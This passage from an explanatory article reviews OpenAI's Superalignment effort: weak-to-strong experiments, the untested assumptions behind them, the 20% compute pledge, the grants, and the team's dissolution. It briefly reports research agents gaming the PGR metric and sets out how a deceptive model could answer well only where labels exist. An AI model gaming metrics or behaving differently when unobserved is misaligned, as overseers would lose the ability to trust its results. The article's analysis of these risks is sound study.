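On Sonnet 4, the best version improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues traced the failure to the first step, where the untrained model's preferences between replies in the production data were too slight to correct the labels. They suspected that they had asked in the wrong way, since they had the model choose A or B in a single word. Letting it reason first, which they had not tried, might have brought out clearer preferences. They also noted that the agents tend to develop methods that exploit features of the particular data and models they work with.

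The result on Sonnet 4 comes from a single attempt with one method, so it does not rule out success at that scale. But it resembles the failure on code, because in both cases the method depended on the student making fairly good judgments before training, and the student did not make them, or at least its outputs did not show them. This could become a serious problem if superhuman knowledge is as hard to elicit as Burns and colleagues feared, since the methods would then work best on questions where the model needed the least help.

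### Assumptions the experiments leave untested

Even a method that worked on every dataset and at every size would solve only part of the problem. The plan also needs base models that do not deceive their trainers, and progress gradual enough to leave time for the research. Burns and colleagues list four further assumptions:

- The judgements that researchers elicit will hold up when they optimize other systems against them, or the plan will need only a little optimization.
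- Future models will have a natural concept of something like honesty, and will extend it to new cases as people would if they understood everything that the model does.
- The first models able to automate alignment research will be only moderately superhuman.
- Researchers can make such a model safe enough to avoid catastrophe without first settling hard philosophical questions about human values.

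The Anthropic agents gamed PGR, which casts doubt on the assumption that elicited judgements will stay reliable under optimization. A reward model built from such judgements would face the same kind of pressure from any system trained against it.

The assumption that base models will not deceive their trainers matters most, because the main experiments measure how well a student does when it has no reason to hide what it knows. A deceptive model could answer well where researchers had correct labels, which would give it a high PGR, and answer differently where they had none. The confidence loss would not help, since it strengthens whatever answer the model already leans towards, honest or not.

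The assumption also covers only base models. Burns and colleagues thought superhuman abilities might come from reinforcement learning rather than from imitating human text. A model that gained its abilities by pursuing rewards over long tasks would be more likely to have its own goals, and the case for trusting a base model would not apply to it.

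## What happened to the grants, the compute pledge and the team

Testing these assumptions would take money and a lot of computing power. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged part of its compute to aligning superintelligence, and in December it opened a grants programme for outside researchers. Its announcements give the terms of both promises. The evidence about what the Superalignment team received comes from a few named people and a larger number who spoke to reporters anonymously, and only the anonymous sources gave percentages.

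### Grants for outside researchers

In its announcement, *Superalignment Fast Grants*, OpenAI offered academic labs, nonprofits and individual researchers grants of $100,000 to $2 million each. Graduate students could apply for a one-year, $150,000 fellowship, half of it a stipend and half for compute and research costs. Applicants needed no experience in alignment, and OpenAI wrote that it was especially keen to bring new people into the field. On the application page, it set a deadline of February 18, 2024, and promised replies within four weeks of that date.

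Weak-to-strong generalization came first among the programme's research directions. OpenAI also invited work on scalable oversight and on interpretability, with an AI "lie detector" as one possible goal. A working lie detector would help with models that hide what they know, a problem the paper's experiments could not address. Other directions included resistance to adversarial attack and the faithfulness of a model's written reasoning, meaning whether it reflects how the model reached its answer.

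OpenAI ran the $10 million grant programme "in partnership with Eric Schmidt", the former chief executive of Google, and its announcement did not state how much of the money each contributed. The total would cover five of the largest grants or a hundred of the smallest.

Leike, Sutskever, Burns and Pavel Izmailov, the paper's second author, contributed to the announcement. OpenAI was due to reply to applicants by mid-March 2024. It dissolved the team two months later, so any student who won a fellowship would have spent most of the year without the group that set it up.

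### What OpenAI pledged

The compute pledge may have been far larger, possibly worth more than a billion dollars, according to an April 2026 New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the investigation at length in *OpenAI #16*. Farrow and Marantz report that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had earlier talked about endowing a prize but began to argue for an in-house team in the spring of 2023. "It was a pretty effective retention tool," Leike told them.

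OpenAI made the compute pledge in its July 5, 2023 post introducing the team. It said it would set aside "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" for "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment". A shorter version at the top of the post leaves out the four years.

The pledge covered 20% of the compute OpenAI had "secured to date" in July 2023, so it did not extend to chips the company bought later. Summaries often leave out this limit and describe the pledge as 20% of OpenAI's computing power. The word "secured" is vague, since it could include capacity that OpenAI had reserved but could not yet use.

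In the Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Jeremy Kahn (2024) quotes a source familiar with the team's work as saying that nobody ever gave the team a clear way to calculate the 20%. The figure might have meant 20% in each of the four years, or 5% a year for a total of 20%. It could also have meant 1% or 2% a year at first, with most of the compute arriving in the fourth year.

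To see how much the choice matters, suppose OpenAI had 100 units of compute in the first year and its total tripled every year, to 300, 900 and 2,700 units. The table shows the compute each reading would require as a share of OpenAI's total for that year.

| Reading of the pledge (invented growth rate) | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units every year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% |
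| 5 units every year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| 2 units a year for three years, then 14 | 2% | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.5% |

Under the first reading, researchers get four times as much compute as under either of the others. OpenAI is growing so fast that all three readings come to require only a small share of its compute, and delay shrinks that share further. The 14 units in the bottom row would have taken 14% of OpenAI's compute in the first year, but they take only 0.5% in the fourth. The readings differ most in the first year, the only year in which the team existed.

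It is also unclear who was supposed to get the compute. OpenAI pledged it to the problem of aligning superintelligence, called the Superalignment team its "chief basic research bet" on that problem, and expected "many teams to contribute". Compute that other teams used on the problem could therefore count toward the pledge. Compute used to make current products such as ChatGPT safer would be harder to count, because OpenAI described the new team's work as an addition to that work.

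### What the team received

Kahn's article appeared on May 21, 2024, days after the team's leaders left. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that the team never got close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. They said it received much less, through the company's ordinary budget, which managers reviewed every quarter. Researchers who needed more between reviews could ask for "flex" compute, but the sources said that senior managers routinely refused the team's requests. The sources also said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals and that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

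One source said that the shortage kept the team from pursuing its more ambitious ideas, though it still managed to produce the weak-to-strong paper.

Leike gave a similar account under his own name. After resigning, he wrote on X that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for several months, that "sometimes we were struggling for compute", and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". These posts support the claim of a shortage, but the passages Kahn quotes contain no percentage or reference to the pledge.

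Five sources said the team's shortage of compute got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman and then, after a staff revolt, took him back. Sutskever had voted for the firing, and the five thought that without him the team had nobody with enough influence to win arguments over compute. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the start. Both accounts could be true, but if the shortage began in the summer of 2023, the loss of Sutskever's influence cannot be its main cause.

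In the New Yorker investigation, four people who had worked on the team or closely with it said that it actually got between 1% and 2% of "the company's compute". A researcher on the team said most of this was on "the oldest cluster with the worst chips". The researchers believed that OpenAI was keeping its better hardware for work that made money. OpenAI disputes this, but in the passage Mowshowitz quotes, its denial does not cover the 1–2% figure.

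This figure isn't directly comparable to the pledged 20%, because the pledge was a share of the July 2023 stock, while the sources gave an undated share of the company's compute. If OpenAI's total had grown since July, 1–2% of it would be a larger share of the July stock. If the total hypothetically tripled every year, 2% of it in May 2024 would equal about 5% of the July 2023 stock. So on generous assumptions, the team might have reached the level of the 5%-a-year reading by the time OpenAI dissolved it, but this would still have been far below 20%. If the sources were counting chips, the age of the hardware would make the real share of computing power smaller.

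Farrow and Marantz also report that Leike complained to Murati, who told him to stop pressing because the commitment had never been realistic. In the quoted passage, they do not identify who described this exchange. If the account is right, it counts against the more lenient readings of the pledge, under which OpenAI could set aside 5% of its 2023 compute each year or put off most of the allocation until the fourth year. A growing company could easily have done either, so an executive who understood the pledge in one of these ways would have had little reason to call it unrealistic.

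Kahn writes that the anonymous sources feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. OpenAI had required departing employees to sign agreements that allowed it to take back shares they had already earned if they criticized it publicly. Altman said that he had not known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed" by it, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was changing its paperwork. Because the sources are anonymous, readers cannot tell whether the four people in The New Yorker were among the half dozen in Fortune, so the two reports may be less independent than they look.

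Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied publicly to Leike. They thanked him and wrote that safety work had to keep pace with "the stakes of each new model". According to Kahn, they wanted to put much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theoretical work about how to make future models safe. Kahn quotes nothing from them about the compute pledge, but the change in emphasis matters for it because the pledge was for research on systems that did not yet exist.

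Mowshowitz considers the promise "massively broken" and argues that it did harm because people relied on it. Researchers may have joined OpenAI or stayed there because they expected the compute, as Leike's remark about retention suggests. The case that OpenAI broke its promise is strong if the pledge meant 20% every year for the team. If OpenAI could deliver most of the compute in the final year, and to any team, it technically has until July 2027. But few researchers deciding whether to join in 2023 would have understood the pledge that way.

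### The end of the team

Sutskever had stopped leading the team long before he formally left OpenAI. Kahn's sources said he did not return to work after Altman's reinstatement, and after Thanksgiving 2023 he neither directed the team nor had access to its work. By their account, he had been absent for about three weeks when the weak-to-strong paper appeared with his name on it.

Sutskever announced his departure in the week of May 13, 2024, and Leike publicly explained his own resignation on May 17. Fortune (2024) reported that Sutskever expressed confidence that the company's AGI would be "both safe and beneficial". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is OpenAI's term for a system about as capable as a person across most tasks.) Leike, by contrast, wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its "core priorities" for some time, "until we reached a breaking point".

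OpenAI then told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs in the company. The team had lasted a little over ten months of its planned four years. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist on leave at OpenAI and a member of the team, wrote at the time in *Openness on OpenAI* that the company was splitting the team up and merging it into others, and that Leike's resignation had come as a shock.

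OpenAI presented the change as a way to bring the researchers closer to its other work. Aaron Holmes of The Information reported that the company said it had folded them into its broader research arm. Alignment researchers may have more influence on new models if they work beside the people training them. But the change left the work without leaders of its own who could argue for compute, which Kahn's sources thought the team had needed. Holmes noted that the new structure seemed to give Altman more direct power. OpenAI also created a Safety and Security Committee to advise its board.

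Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, gave a later date for the Superalignment team's end when she testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), she said she learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would dissolve her team and also disband Superalignment. Kahn and Aaronson both described the breakup as it happened in May 2024, so the earlier date is much more likely to be right.

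Musk's lawyers had called Campbell as a witness. She testified that OpenAI had become less focused on research and more focused on commercial products, and that without the work of such teams it "would be difficult to achieve the mission". Under cross-examination, she agreed that commercial AI products needed large amounts of compute, but said the mission did not necessarily need it. The Mendocino Voice's account of her testimony does not mention the 20% pledge. The judge later accepted an advisory jury's verdict for OpenAI and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. The case was about whether OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission, so the outcome does not settle whether the company kept its compute pledge.

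Leike joined Anthropic, where he worked with other researchers on the 2026 search for better weak-to-strong methods. By May 2024, Kahn counted at least six other safety researchers from different teams who had left OpenAI in recent months. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, said he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership" and its ability to handle AGI responsibly.

### OpenAI's later arrangements

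OpenAI kept creating and reorganizing groups with related aims. In September 2024 Altman announced a team called Mission Alignment, according to the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 (2026). Despite its similar name, this team was concerned with the company's mission and was not necessarily a successor to the Superalignment team, which studied how to supervise superhuman models.

The status of another safety group, the Preparedness team, is disputed. Its job was to assess whether OpenAI's models posed catastrophic risks, not to find ways to align them. According to Ana Maria Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July 2026, but OpenAI says it still exists.

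In August 2026 OpenAI said that new safety monitoring had added about 20% to its compute costs, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. That happens to be the same percentage as in the pledge. If the figure applied to all of the company's computing, monitoring would take about a sixth of the new total (20/120). That would be a very large expense, and probably far more compute than a fifth of what OpenAI had in July 2023. But the pledge was for research on how to align much more capable systems, so spending on monitoring current ones does not fulfil it.

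OpenAI has also given outsiders a role. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, 2026, announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would independently evaluate the alignment of OpenAI's models, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. The areas listed for assessment do not include how much compute OpenAI gives to alignment research. The assessors can publish their findings, although OpenAI may remove confidential information and ask for delays. Their reports could make the public less dependent on anonymous employees for news about safety at the company. That dependence remains a concern because OpenAI has had to defend firing several safety researchers over an alleged "breach of trust". The researchers said their dismissal would make other safety staff afraid to raise concerns, as CBS News reported in *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers*.
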